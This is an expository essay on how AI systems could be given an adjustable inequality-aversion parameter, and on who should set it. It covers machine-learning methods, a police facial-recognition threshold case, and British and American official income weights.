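A language model can be given the setting as a sentence in the request. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single model that takes an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" at the start of a request. During training, its reward was the weighted sum of its scores on the qualities named. *One Model for All* (2026) also trains a model once and steers it afterwards. It calls this "controllability", as opposed to alignment with one preference the developer has fixed. Neither method sets ε, because the weights balance qualities of an answer, not outcomes for different people. But both show that a language model can learn to vary its behaviour with numbers it receives after training.

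Lee and colleagues also found that the results depend on which preference weights a developer trains on. For harmlessness and helpfulness, training mostly on balanced weights was enough. For humour and helpfulness, doing so collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could offer, and training mostly on lopsided weights restored it. Because nobody knows beforehand which weights will be difficult, their method keeps shifting the training towards those on which the model currently scores worst. It produced the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks. Training took about nine hours of graphics-processor time, less than half as much as any alternative and a tenth as much as training a separate model for each preference.

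This method would have to be changed to work for ε. The power mean of any unequal outcome falls as ε rises, so a search for the lowest score would tend towards the highest ε, even if the system performed well there. The developer would have to compare each score with the best score achievable at the same ε, and that best score is usually unknown.

### Turning ε into weights

Translating ε into weights can fail, even though weights are much easier to work with. Fan and colleagues imagine a logistics company whose delivery system neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the weights on those locations, the system starts to neglect others. A similar problem arose in their simulated taxi service. They searched for the weights that did best at ε = 1, but the weighted system still scored lowest of all the methods they compared, because it concentrated on the easiest journeys.

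Yet suitable weights exist, at least for the welfare of expected outcomes. A system can choose at random between policies, so it can reach any mixture of their expected outcomes. At the best mixture, no small shift raises the welfare score. The effect of a small shift is the sum over everyone of each person's gain or loss times the value of an extra unit to that person. With those values as weights, no shift raises the weighted sum either. For a power mean, the weight of a person who expects x is proportional to 1/x^ε, so people who expect less get higher weights.

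Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, work through a small case. A system chooses between two actions that affect persons A and B. The first gives them 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3 and 1. At ε = 1 the best policy takes the first action 58% of the time. The same calculation for other values of ε gives the remaining rows:

| Setting | How often the system takes the first action | Expected outcomes for A and B | Matching weights for A and B |
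|---|---|---|---|
| ε below 0.29 | Always | 1 and 4 | Various |
| ε = 1 | 58% | 1.83 and 2.75 | 3 to 2 |
| ε = 2 | 49% | 2.02 and 2.47 | 3 to 2 |
| Max-min | 40% | 2.20 and 2.20 | 3 to 2 |

The last three rows have the same weights but different policies. With weights of 3 to 2, each action has a weighted sum of 11, so every mixture of the two is tied for best. The tied policies include the right one, but also one that always takes the second action and leaves B with 1. A deployer who could adjust only the weights could not make this system use ε = 2 rather than ε = 1.

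The weights also depend on the environment. Suppose the second action gave A 6 instead of 3. At ε = 1 the matching weights would become 3 to 5, with B now weighted more heavily. If the deployer kept the old weights of 3 to 2, the system would always take the second action, and B would get 1 instead of the 2.3 that the best policy provides. Anyone who keeps the weights fixed when the environment changes therefore changes the trade-off, perhaps without noticing.

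All of this concerns the welfare of expected outcomes. Under expected welfare, the system in the table would take the first action whatever the value of ε, because outcomes of 1 and 4 are better than outcomes of 1 and 3 when it doesn't matter who gets which.

FairDICE finds the weights and the policy together. It learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions, so it doesn't need to experiment on anyone. The method has four main steps:

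1. Introduce a target for each person's expected total.
2. Attach a price to any gap between the target and what the policy delivers. At the solution this price equals the value of an extra unit to that person, so it is also the person's weight.
3. Penalise policies that stray far from the recorded decisions, since the records say little about actions that were rare.
4. Adjust prices and policy until they agree.

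The penalty also breaks the ties. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that with the penalty, the weighted problem and the welfare problem have the same single solution. If the first action made up 70% of the records in their small case, the best policy would take it 66% of the time instead of 58%. This is a drawback of the method, because the result moves towards past practice, which may have been unfair.

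In one test, a simulated agent could walk to any of three goals, each rewarding a different person. FairDICE learned from records of 300 runs of random movement. With ε = 0, the agent mostly went to the nearest goal and collected a total reward of 0.086. With ε = 1, it collected 0.082, about 5% less, but divided it almost evenly, scoring 0.996 on an index where 1 means complete equality, compared with 0.5 for ε = 0. On five simulated robot tasks with two goals each, FairDICE matched or beat the best results that other methods achieved across 30 different weightings.

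FairDICE must be trained again for each new value of ε, though on the same records. A developer could train it once for each of several values and store the resulting weights, but would have to do so again whenever the environment changed.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) comes closer to an adjustable exponent for language models. The method starts with one trained model per goal and defines the set of score combinations whose power mean reaches a chosen target. It finds the direction from the current scores to the nearest combination in that set, uses that direction as a set of weights, solves the weighted problem, and repeats from the new scores. Solving a weighted problem takes almost no training, because one can combine the models' next-word probabilities, giving each model influence in proportion to its weight. According to Xiong and Singh, the only earlier method for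 power means in language models had to retrain the whole model whenever the exponent changed. Their method still requires training, storing and running a model for every goal, so if the goals were the interests of different people, it would be practical only for a few people or groups.

### Steering a finished policy

Sometimes a deployer cannot retrain a system that was trained to maximise the total. Siddique, Li and colleagues leave such a policy unchanged and steer its choices with a second network, the critic. They run the finished policy with occasional random actions and record the running totals and the change in the welfare score at each step. From these records, the critic learns to predict how much each possible action will add to the final welfare score. When the system is in use, the method multiplies the policy's probability of each action by e^(λ × the critic's prediction) and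 rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that without steering the policy would take one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and the critic scores them −1 and +1. At λ = 0 the shares stay the same. The second action's share rises to 65% at λ = 1 and to 93% at λ = 2. No value of λ can make the policy take an action it would never take without steering.

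To use the method, the deployer must have access to the policy's probabilities or scores for each action, be able to observe each person's reward separately while the system runs, and have time to train the critic beforehand. The theoretical guarantee is limited to policies close to the original, because the critic's predictions are based on the assumption that the system will go back to its old behaviour after the current step.

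Siddique and colleagues tested the method on the otters and abalone, on collecting three resources in a maze of four rooms, and on harvesting four crops that regrow at different speeds. The species, resources and crops stood in for people. The table shows the average results in the last two tasks for PPO, one of the three training algorithms they used. Spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a lower spread means a more equal result.

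| Task | Policy | Total reward | Spread | Reward of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Trained on the total | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Four rooms | Same policy, steered | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Four rooms | Trained on the Gini score | 280 | 0.29 | 57.05 |
| Harvest | Trained on the total | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Harvest | Same policy, steered | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Harvest | Trained on the Gini score | 483 | 0.28 | 52.12 |

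Steering reduced the spread in both tasks, but the worst-off still got almost nothing, so someone with a high ε would see hardly any improvement, while training on the Gini score from the start made a very large difference. The contrast was less clear with the other two algorithms. In the harvest task, training them on the Gini score left the worst-off with 0.00 and 0.05, no better than steering did. Steering worked best with the otters and abalone, where it produced the most equal populations of any method and the highest numbers for the scarcer species.

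Steering towards equality raised the total in the harvest task by about 15%. This is odd, because steering could not have raised the total if the original policy had already maximised it. The original policy had probably not learned its task well, so the test gives little evidence of how much steering would lower the total for a system that had.

Like the earlier work with Envelope, this method uses Gini weights rather than power means, and these weights cannot be converted into a single ε. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make the poorer person's gain count 2.3 times as much as the richer person's, however far apart the two are. A power mean gives the same ratio at ε = 1.2 if one person has twice as much as the other, but at ε = 0.37 if one has ten times as much. The method would also work with a power mean, since it applies to any welfare function that rewards gains, treats people alike and favours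 transfers to the worse-off.

λ only determines how far the critic can override the original policy. The Gini weights are set when the critic is trained, so a deployer would need a new critic to change ε, the inequality aversion itself. In these tests, training a critic took half as many steps as training the original PPO policy, which is still not trivial. The method also rescales the critic's scores at every step to keep their spread constant, so the critic has just as much influence when the choice hardly matters for anyone as when a great deal depends on it. To avoid training a new critic for each ε, a developer could train one that takes ε as an input, which would combine steering with a parameter-conditioned policy.

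### Limits of adjusting the value later

A network that accepts any number as a setting will produce some behaviour for every number, but if it was trained on values of ε from 0 to 3, nothing guarantees that it will behave sensibly at 10. Even settings within the range can turn out badly if training seldom covers them, as in the humour example from Lee and colleagues. A developer can refuse values outside a tested range, but the developer then chooses the range for every user.

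All of these methods also need a separate measure of each person's reward, and the policies that take account of history need it while the system is running. A delivery company can count the parcels that reach each district. A chat assistant that drafts a staff rota gets no data on how the rota affected each employee, so it has no running totals. The number of people matters too. Fan and colleagues found that learning slowed as they added people, and the simulations described here had at most eight separate rewards. A system that serves thousands would have to combine people into groups, and equality between groups can hide a lot of inequality within them.

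Finally, every setting needs testing. The FairDICE robot experiments used 30 weightings for each rival method, with five training runs per weighting and ten trials per run, or 1,500 trials for one method on one task. ε has an advantage over weights because it is a single number however many people there are. Testing thirty values of ε would take the same amount of work for ten people as for two, whereas there are 92,378 ways to divide weights among ten people in steps of 10%. But behaviour can change abruptly between two tested values, as it did with the three plans at about 0.64, and results from one hospital's patients may not hold for another's. A small portfolio of fixed policies, like those that Kim and colleagues compute for their healthcare organisation, would leave only a few behaviours to test.

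## The case for letting deployers or users choose the value

People who want the deployer to set ε usually argue that AI systems do too many kinds of work for one value to suit them all. A clinic scheduling treatment may want to put the sickest patients far ahead, because a missed appointment could kill them. A delivery firm mostly divides small delays among its customers, so it can reasonably focus on reducing the total delay. A school using an assistant to plan tutoring might favour struggling pupils for most of the year and the class average just before an exam. A developer who sells one model to thousands of organisations cannot work out a value for each.

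The deployer knows more than the developer about how the parameter will affect decisions. Its effect depends on what counts as an outcome and where zero lies, and a clinic is better placed to decide both because it knows, for example, which patients can get treatment elsewhere. A clinic that sets the value itself can also respond faster. If half its nurses fall ill, it may want different priorities that week, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

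*Computable Fairness* (2026) takes this last argument further. It says that people have typically imposed the parameter from outside, as a philosophical or political choice, and proposes that the system compute and adjust it in real time instead. But someone would still have to write the rule for adjusting it, which outsiders would find harder to judge than a number.

The fullest philosophical support for varying the value comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, instead of the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They accept a single numerical objective for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can readily say how much comfort they would give up for a lower price. But they warn that a model of people's judgments in one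 context is unlikely to hold in another. As a partial solution, they suggest that a system could weigh several values differently in each context and let users switch between modes. ε could also change with the mode.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument supports different values of ε for different kinds of work, but not a free choice for each organisation. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which in a clinic would include the patients. They also tie the standards to the system's role, so two clinics that do the same work would presumably share them, and people could agree on them in advance for a whole class of systems. They might object to using ε at all, since they doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all consequences.

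### Deployers' incentives

A deployer that earns its money from total output has a reason to set ε to 0. Suppose a firm receives £1 for every unit of outcome in the three-plan example. It would earn £19 from plan A (chosen at ε = 0), £16 from plan B (ε = 1) and £12 from plan C (max-min). Moving from ε = 0 to ε = 1 would cut its income by 16%, and moving to max-min would cut it by 37%. At ε = 0, the third person gets 1 unit instead of the 3 they would get under plan B or the 4 under plan C, and the firm may never hear from them.

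*Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) found a similar trade-off in more realistic data, from Alibaba and Microsoft Azure. It tested ways of dividing computing resources under two fairness requirements: that nobody does worse than they would with an equal share, and that nobody prefers someone else's allocation to their own. Enforcing either requirement more strictly generally lowered total utility.

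Payment terms can also push a deployer the other way. If the firm's customer paid only when everybody got at least 3, the firm would choose plan B even if it didn't care about inequality. Whoever writes the contract may then influence the distribution more than whoever sets ε.

In one documented case, British police forces, as deployers, got a fairness-related setting changed, although the setting was a match threshold and not ε. Their software compares a suspect's picture, for instance from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. It returns faces whose similarity passes the threshold, so a lower threshold produces more possible matches, including more wrong ones.

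Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of later tests, so the number with a possible match would fall from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

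Those figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. Some of the matches were presumably right, and victims of crime have an interest in those. But the forces that asked for the lower threshold got the leads, while much of the harm fell on the people the system wrongly suggested. The later tests by the National Physical Laboratory found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, as Digit.fyi reports.

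The government's defence is that a trained user and an investigating officer check every match, but this protection has gaps. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was not evidence, and others acted on matches without enough further enquiry.

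But deployers don't always resist. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe a force that suspended its live cameras after academics found the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

This evidence comes from journalists and official documents. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to follow operators as they adjust a fairness setting in a working system. The closest research uses stored data or simulations. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), for example, varies the weights on safety, efficiency and equity in a system that decides where to spend a limited number of interventions. Putting more weight on equity lowered predictive performance, and only more interventions could substantially raise the total risk the system caught. A deployer usually controls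 the number of interventions too, and it may affect the worst-off more than the weights do.

### Users with a stake in the result

A user is often one of the people the system affects, so if users act from self-interest, the outcome can depend on which of them sets ε. In the three-plan example, persons 1 and 2 do best under plan A, so either would set ε below about 0.64. Person 3 does best under plan C and would set it above about 4.3. None of them would choose a value in between, which would select plan B, even though B is everyone's second choice.

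The formula does limit how far users can favour themselves, because it treats everybody alike. Suppose a fourth plan had outcomes of 4, 12 and 1. Person 2 would like it best, but no ε of 0 or more would select it, since plan A scores higher at every finite setting and plan C wins at max-min. If users could instead set a separate weight for each person, person 2 could get the fourth plan by putting all the weight on themselves. This is a good reason to offer users ε rather than individual weights.

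In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how much people's own position affects the principle they choose, using five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four, whose other three members were in fact computer-controlled, and earned a bonus for harvesting trees from a field. Some fields had far more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible. In four of the five studies, people who already knew their position were less likely to choose helping the worst-off than people who chose before finding out.

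In one of the larger studies, the researchers then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. Some participants had known their position the first time and had picked a principle that helped them then but no longer would. Among these, only 30% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that principle, and 33% of those who had chosen the largest harvest kept theirs. Among people who had first chosen without knowing their position, 66% stayed with helping the worst-off, although it no longer helped them. The second choice was hypothetical, with no money at stake, but the results still suggest that users should set ε before they know who will benefit. Staff could agree on a value for the holiday rota, for example, before anyone asks for particular dates.

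Letting each user choose works well when the choice affects only that user. The power mean of a single outcome is that outcome, so ε then makes no difference. The user instead adjusts the balance between their own aims, such as cost and comfort, and nobody else loses if they choose oddly. Users also have a strong claim to set ε when they divide something that is theirs to give, such as a donation to charity.

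A shared resource is different because it can only be divided once. Ten employees may each favour a different value of ε, but they share one rota, and if each of them can change the setting, the last to do so decides for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see no great loss if each party runs its own system for its own goals, provided the system hardly affects outsiders. But they warn that disagreement could lead to destructive conflict or let some operators gain at other people's expense when the effects on others are large.

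Philosophers have argued about a similar choice for self-driving cars. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) describes a proposed "ethical knob" that would let passengers decide how their car handles a dilemma. It also includes the objection that selfish settings might leave society worse off than a rule requiring everyone to minimise harm.

To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a one-in-a-million chance each year of riding in a car that can save them only by killing two people in other cars. On average, each person then has a two-in-a-million chance of being one of those two. Each person's annual risk of dying this way is two in a million if all cars protect their own passenger, and one in a million if all cars minimise deaths. Yet whatever other people choose, each person can lower their own risk by one in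 a million by setting their car to protect them.

People do seem tempted to favour themselves. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) recounts a 2016 finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that people favour utilitarian choices by cars in the abstract but resist them for themselves and their families. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against having any ethics settings, personal or mandatory. Doing without settings would be hard in a system that allocates treatment or working hours, because any division favours somebody, even if nobody has set the parameter.

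### Defaults, ranges and records

A developer can also let deployers or users adjust ε within limits. The simplest design is a default that they can change. Those with no special needs don't have to choose a value, and a clinic with unusual patients can still change it.

Most people would probably keep the default, judging by other software. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) offered Google users $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% accepted. Two months later, Bing still had a 46% share among those who had accepted. Of the people who kept using it, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to do so. When the researchers required another group to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing.

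The strength of a default depends on the design and the market. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that official changes to default settings lowered Google's market share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey.

AI products provide some evidence too. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of Plus subscribers used its reasoning models on a given day when they had to select them from a menu. Some of the others may not have needed those models.

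If users behave the same way with ε, the developer's default will apply in most cases and will need as much justification as a fixed value. Deployers with a strong interest in the result are less likely to keep the default; the police forces, for example, got their threshold changed back within about a month. The people who change a default may therefore be mainly those who gain from changing it.

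A permitted range limits how far deployers or users can move the value. OpenAI's Model Spec already sets similar limits on how far they can change the general behaviour of its models.

A range can also exclude settings that backfire. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) reports a simulation of 1,000 ride-hailing vehicles in Manhattan. With one existing method, setting the fairness weight too high made the results for drivers less fair than with no adjustment. The paper's own method did not have this problem, so the safe range depends on the system, and someone has to find it by testing.

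How much freedom a range gives a deployer depends on the case. With the three plans, any value from 1 to 4 selects plan B, so a deployer confined to that range cannot change which plan is selected, whereas a range of 0.5 to 1 allows both A and B. The rule must also fix the scale, or a deployer who could not lower ε could still get plan A by moving the scale's zero point.

Logging each change to the setting, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever made it, makes it harder to change the setting quietly. Publishing the log lets outsiders check it. In the police case, the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, said it was "disappointing"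 that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reported that nothing in law directed forces on which threshold to use for live cameras. Settling who is liable when a deployer changes a setting would also help.

A published number means little to most people, so deployers would also have to state who gains and who loses. In the three-plan example, a deployer that wanted to lower ε from 1 to 0.5 would have to state that person 1 would gain 3 units, person 2 would gain 2, and person 3 would lose 2 of their 3. For the police threshold, the statement would have listed the extra leads alongside the false positive rate for each ethnic group. The chiefs' council would have had to test both thresholds on each group to produce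 that statement before it reversed its decision.

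## The case for a value set by a public authority

A public authority in a democracy has a mandate from the people whose outcomes AI systems change, which developers and deployers lack. It can require every hospital in a country to use the same value of ε, and it can publish its reasons. If enough people dislike the result, they can vote for a government that will change the value. The authority can also set different values for different areas, such as health and housing.

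Governments already make a similar choice. When officials compare a flood barrier with a bypass, they have to decide how much more, if at all, a pound counts when it goes to a poorer household. Some governments publish an exponent for this purpose. The exponent is an income elasticity, so it doesn't settle how much unequal well-being matters. It is still the main precedent for an official ε, and the values used in Britain and the United States have both recently been disputed.

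### The British formula

The British exponent appears in HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the official guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects. Government departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant spending, and they should use it for regulations too. The edition of February 2026 gives each income group a weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

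Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same income. Then they multiply each group's gain or loss by its weight. A household on half the national median has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so £100 for that household counts as £246. A household on twice the median has a weight of about 0.41, so £100 counts as £41.

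Suppose a scheme would bring £1 million to households on half the median and cost households on twice the median £2 million. Before weighting, it has a net loss of £1 million. Weighting raises the gain to £2.46 million and lowers the loss to £0.81 million, which gives a net gain of £1.65 million. The scheme would pass the weighted test as long as the cost to the richer households stayed below about £6.1 million.

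The Treasury treats the weighted figure as one input to a decision. Officials must present it beside the unweighted one so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. Many appraisals don't use weights at all. If a proposal hardly affects the distribution of income, a short description is enough. The Treasury asks for estimates of each group's welfare only when redistribution is an aim or the effects are very large. Ministers then balance the figures against risks, effects on the public finances and benefits that can't be valued in money.

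Officials must also calculate "switching values" for the option they prefer, which are how far each assumption would have to move before the option stopped being good value for money. The exponent also has a switching value. In the scheme above it is 0.5, so anyone who accepts a higher exponent should approve the scheme, whether they favour 1.0 or 1.5. In the earlier example of three plans, 0.64 and 4.3 are switching values for ε. An authority could ask for such figures even if it never prescribed a value, because they show which disagreements about ε affect a decision.

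### Two values for one idea

The Treasury uses the same idea to compare people alive now with people in the future, who will probably be richer. Its supplementary guidance, *Discounting* (2026), set the discount rate in February at 3.5% a year. Of this, 0.5 percentage points reflect impatience and 1 point covers catastrophes and other risks that appraisals leave out. The other 2 points, calculated by multiplying expected growth of 2% a year by an elasticity of 1.0, are included because an extra pound will be worth less to richer people.

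If the Treasury had used 1.3 here, as it does in the weights, the last part would have been 2.6 points and the rate 4.1%. A benefit of £100 in thirty years would then be worth £30 today instead of £36.

The Treasury uses 1.3 in its weights and 1.0 in its discounting guidance, although by its own descriptions the two numbers measure nearly the same thing. It bases the 1.3 in the weights on a review of international evidence. The 1.0 comes from its own 2003 edition of the Green Book. The other two elasticities that the discounting guidance cites, 1.3 and 1.5, come from academic studies published in 2008 and 2018.

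The Treasury presents both numbers as estimates of a fact about money, and if they are, they should be about the same. Someone could defend the gap by arguing that inequality among people alive today is worse than inequality between generations and so deserves a higher exponent, but that is an ethical view. The gap suggests that an official number can contain an unstated moral judgment, or just an old habit. If a ministry published an ε for AI systems, that number could easily contain one too.

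### The 2026 review

In December 2025 the Treasury appointed two outside economists to review the discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend using 1.25 in both the discount rate and the weights. They consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible, which puts the discount rate's old value of 1.0 at the bottom of the range. They say they matched the two numbers for simplicity, but add that survey responses and expert opinion also favoured a value above 1.0. The change would hardly affect the weights, since a household on half the median would have a weight of 2.38 instead of 2.46.

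The Treasury's Green Book treats the 1.3 as an estimate of how the value of money falls as income rises. Freeman and Groom call it an "inequality aversion parameter" and say it is conceptually similar to the elasticity used in discounting. The weights fit either description, so the same number can appear as a finding in one official document and as a value judgment in another.

They start by asking what "welfare" means, because each interpretation suggests a different way of estimating the parameters. They then use evidence where it exists and judgment where it doesn't. They tell the Treasury not to take the discounting formula too literally. With their preferred values, the formula gives a rate of 1.875% before any allowance for project risk. An elasticity of 1 would have given 1.5%, and an elasticity of 1.5 would have given 2.25%. After comparing the 1.875% rate with government bond yields,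 their survey and other countries' practice, they recommend 2% and then add one percentage point for risk.

Under the principle of consistency, no department should have its own discount rate unless its projects differ in length or risk, and departments that want an exemption must persuade the Treasury. A health regulator could manage ε in the same way. Every hospital would use the official value unless it could show why its patients needed a different one. Hospitals could then use their local knowledge, but the regulator would decide whether it justified a change.

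Another principle is that the guidance should give only one discount rate for any given length and risk. Freeman and Groom would stop testing how results change at other rates because, they argue, a present value should reflect the Treasury's "single best view of what constitutes social welfare". For projects that affect later generations, officials would also report the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people could discuss fairness separately.

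A single rate stops officials from picking whichever figure favours their project, but it also hides how much a result depends on a disputed number. The Green Book's rule for distributional weights, which requires results both with and without the weights, seems the better model for ε. People who disagree about ε often disagree about values, so more evidence may not resolve the disagreement, and they need to see whether it changes the result in the case at hand.

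The review also shows whom a finance ministry tends to consult. The survey was open to anyone, but Freeman and Groom publicised it mainly among academics. They posted it on social media, asked three learned societies to pass it on, and sent 70 emails to contacts in economics and finance departments. They also held panels with academic experts and met officials who use discount rates. Unlike the surveys of inequality aversion by Layard and Oparina and others, this consultation did not sample the public.

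Freeman and Groom also did not treat the survey as a vote. Many respondents wanted the allowance for risk to vary between projects, but they decided against it because the evidence was not yet good enough and the extra work would be disproportionate for many projects. That is reasonable for a question about financial risk, but it is harder to see why economists' opinions should count for more than anyone else's on how much priority poor households deserve.

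### What voters can change

The process responded to politics. Freeman and Groom trace its origin to January 2025, when Rachel Reeves, then the finance minister, promised a review of the Green Book that would give all regions a fair hearing. That review recorded complaints that the guidance dealt badly with projects meant to transform a place, and the Treasury commissioned the discount rate review in response. Under the terms of the discount rate review, the two economists had full authority over what they published, and the Treasury could reject their advice.

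The Treasury accepted the headline recommendation. The government lowered the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. A formal response followed on October 28, budget day (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). HM Treasury updated the Green Book the same day. The reason given in its log is changes in "the approach to discounting", with no mention of the weights.

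So public pressure can influence a technical parameter, but here it did so indirectly. The politicians talked about regions and growth, and a voter who objected to the exponent of 1.3 would have had no party to vote for on that issue. Responsibility was also spread over several people. The finance minister who began the process did not finish it, since John Healey held the post by the time of the response, according to the American radio station WDEZ.

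Official numbers can also go years without anyone correcting them. The growth rate of 2% in the discounting formula is the average for 1949 to 1999, and the Treasury was still using it in February 2026. The elasticity of 1.0 dates back to at least 2003 and has stayed the same through several changes of government. Freeman and Groom want a review at least every five years, concentrating on growth. That may be often enough for road projects, but developers replace their AI models far more often, and a value of ε that worked acceptably with one system can have quite different effects in the next.

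### The American weights and their repeal

The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation from within the White House, issues Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on analysing proposed rules. A November 2023 revision allowed agencies to weight gains and losses by income. It used the British formula with an exponent of 1.4, which it described as the income elasticity of marginal utility.

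The table compares the official and proposed exponents. The last column gives the largest loss to households on twice the median that would be worth accepting for a gain of 1 to households on half the median.

| Exponent | Where it appears | Weight at half the median | Weight at twice the median | Largest justified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | British discounting guidance, February 2026 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
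| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 2.38 | 0.42 | 5.7 |
| 1.3 | British income weights, February 2026 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| 1.4 | American income weights, 2023 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7.0 |

The differences are modest compared with the decision to use weights at all. With no weights, the last column would be 1.

In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi objects, among other things, that the American weights assume everybody gets the same well-being from the same income. This is clearly false for individuals. Someone with a serious disability may need far more money than a neighbour to live equally well, and an income weight ignores that. But an analysis without weights assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a cleaner and a millionaire, which is even less plausible. The objection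 is a good reason to doubt that 1.4 is precise, but gives much less reason to weight every dollar equally.

Viscusi also argues that the weights penalise people with higher incomes considerably, and that applying them to property losses could cause large inefficiencies. An agency might have to choose between two flood barriers, one that would save $100,000 of property belonging to households on twice the median income and one that would save $20,000 belonging to households on half the median. With an exponent of 1.4, the first saving would count as about $37,900 and the second as about $52,800, so the agency would build the second barrier, and a flood would destroy $80,000 more property than if it had built the first.

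Economists who oppose weights usually say that the agency should build the first barrier and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. The richer households could pay the poorer ones $20,000 for their losses and still be $80,000 better off. But an agency that builds flood barriers usually can't arrange that payment, and without it the poorer households lose $20,000. Most AI systems can't arrange such payments either. A system that schedules repairs for a housing association, for example, cannot tax the tenants whose repairs come first to compensate those who wait.

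A further dispute concerns risks to life. Richer people will pay more for a small reduction in their risk of dying, but American agencies generally use one average value for everyone, which already favours poorer people compared with using what each group would pay. Viscusi criticises the assumption that this effect exactly cancels the weights, citing evidence on how fast the amount people will pay rises with income. The two cancel only if that amount rises with income at the same rate as the value of a dollar falls. If it rose in proportion to income, weights with an exponent of 1.4 would make the same risk reduction count 1.32 times as much for a household on half the median income as for one on the median. A designer who combines an official weight with a price that somebody else has already adjusted could make this kind of mistake without noticing.

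*Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, makes the opposite case. The centre, an American research organisation, had supported the 2023 revision. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures a benefit by its dollar value, so richer people have more influence on the total even if they gain no more well-being. The centre argues that weights correct for this by putting everyone's welfare on "a level playing field", which stops the analysis from favouring the rich without making it favour the poor.

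That defence depends on knowing how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. Hammitt, who doubts such estimates, concludes that weights "must be chosen judgmentally". If he is right, the choice of 1.4 was partly political. A government can still legitimately make such a choice, and is arguably better suited to it than a panel of economists, but it should present the value as a choice.

On January 31, 2025, less than fifteen months after the revision, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which does not endorse weighting. Supporters of public control have little reason to object, because they argue that elections should be able to change official values. The reversal still left a value judgment in place, since agencies that add up unweighted dollars give everyone a weight of 1.

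The Washington Center for Equitable Growth published its defence in November 2025, after the repeal, for nonprofit organisations and some state and local agencies as well as federal ones. The Center mainly argues that the method is practical and that analysts often give up on it without finding out whether they could use it. A middle course is for a central authority to publish a method and let other bodies decide whether to use it. A government could do this for ε, though deployers who profit from a low value would have little reason to adopt the method.

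### "Government House" utilitarianism

An old philosophical objection applies to all official numbers of this kind. In the introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams describe what they call "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, an elite runs society to maximise total welfare, while most of the people it governs may not share its beliefs. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had accepted that acting on utilitarian reasons in secret could sometimes be right. Sen and Williams object that this treats the governed as people to be managed well, without giving them a chance to dispute the principle behind that management.

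The political philosopher Robert Goodin took up the label and defended it in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). Officials make rules for large numbers of people they will never meet. They know roughly how a rule will affect typical households but little about each person, so a general calculation of welfare suits them better than it suits a parent or a friend. They also have to act in the open, which removes the secrecy that people find most repellent in Sidgwick's view. This is a strong argument for officials using some formula, but it doesn't establish how much extra weight they should give the worse-off.

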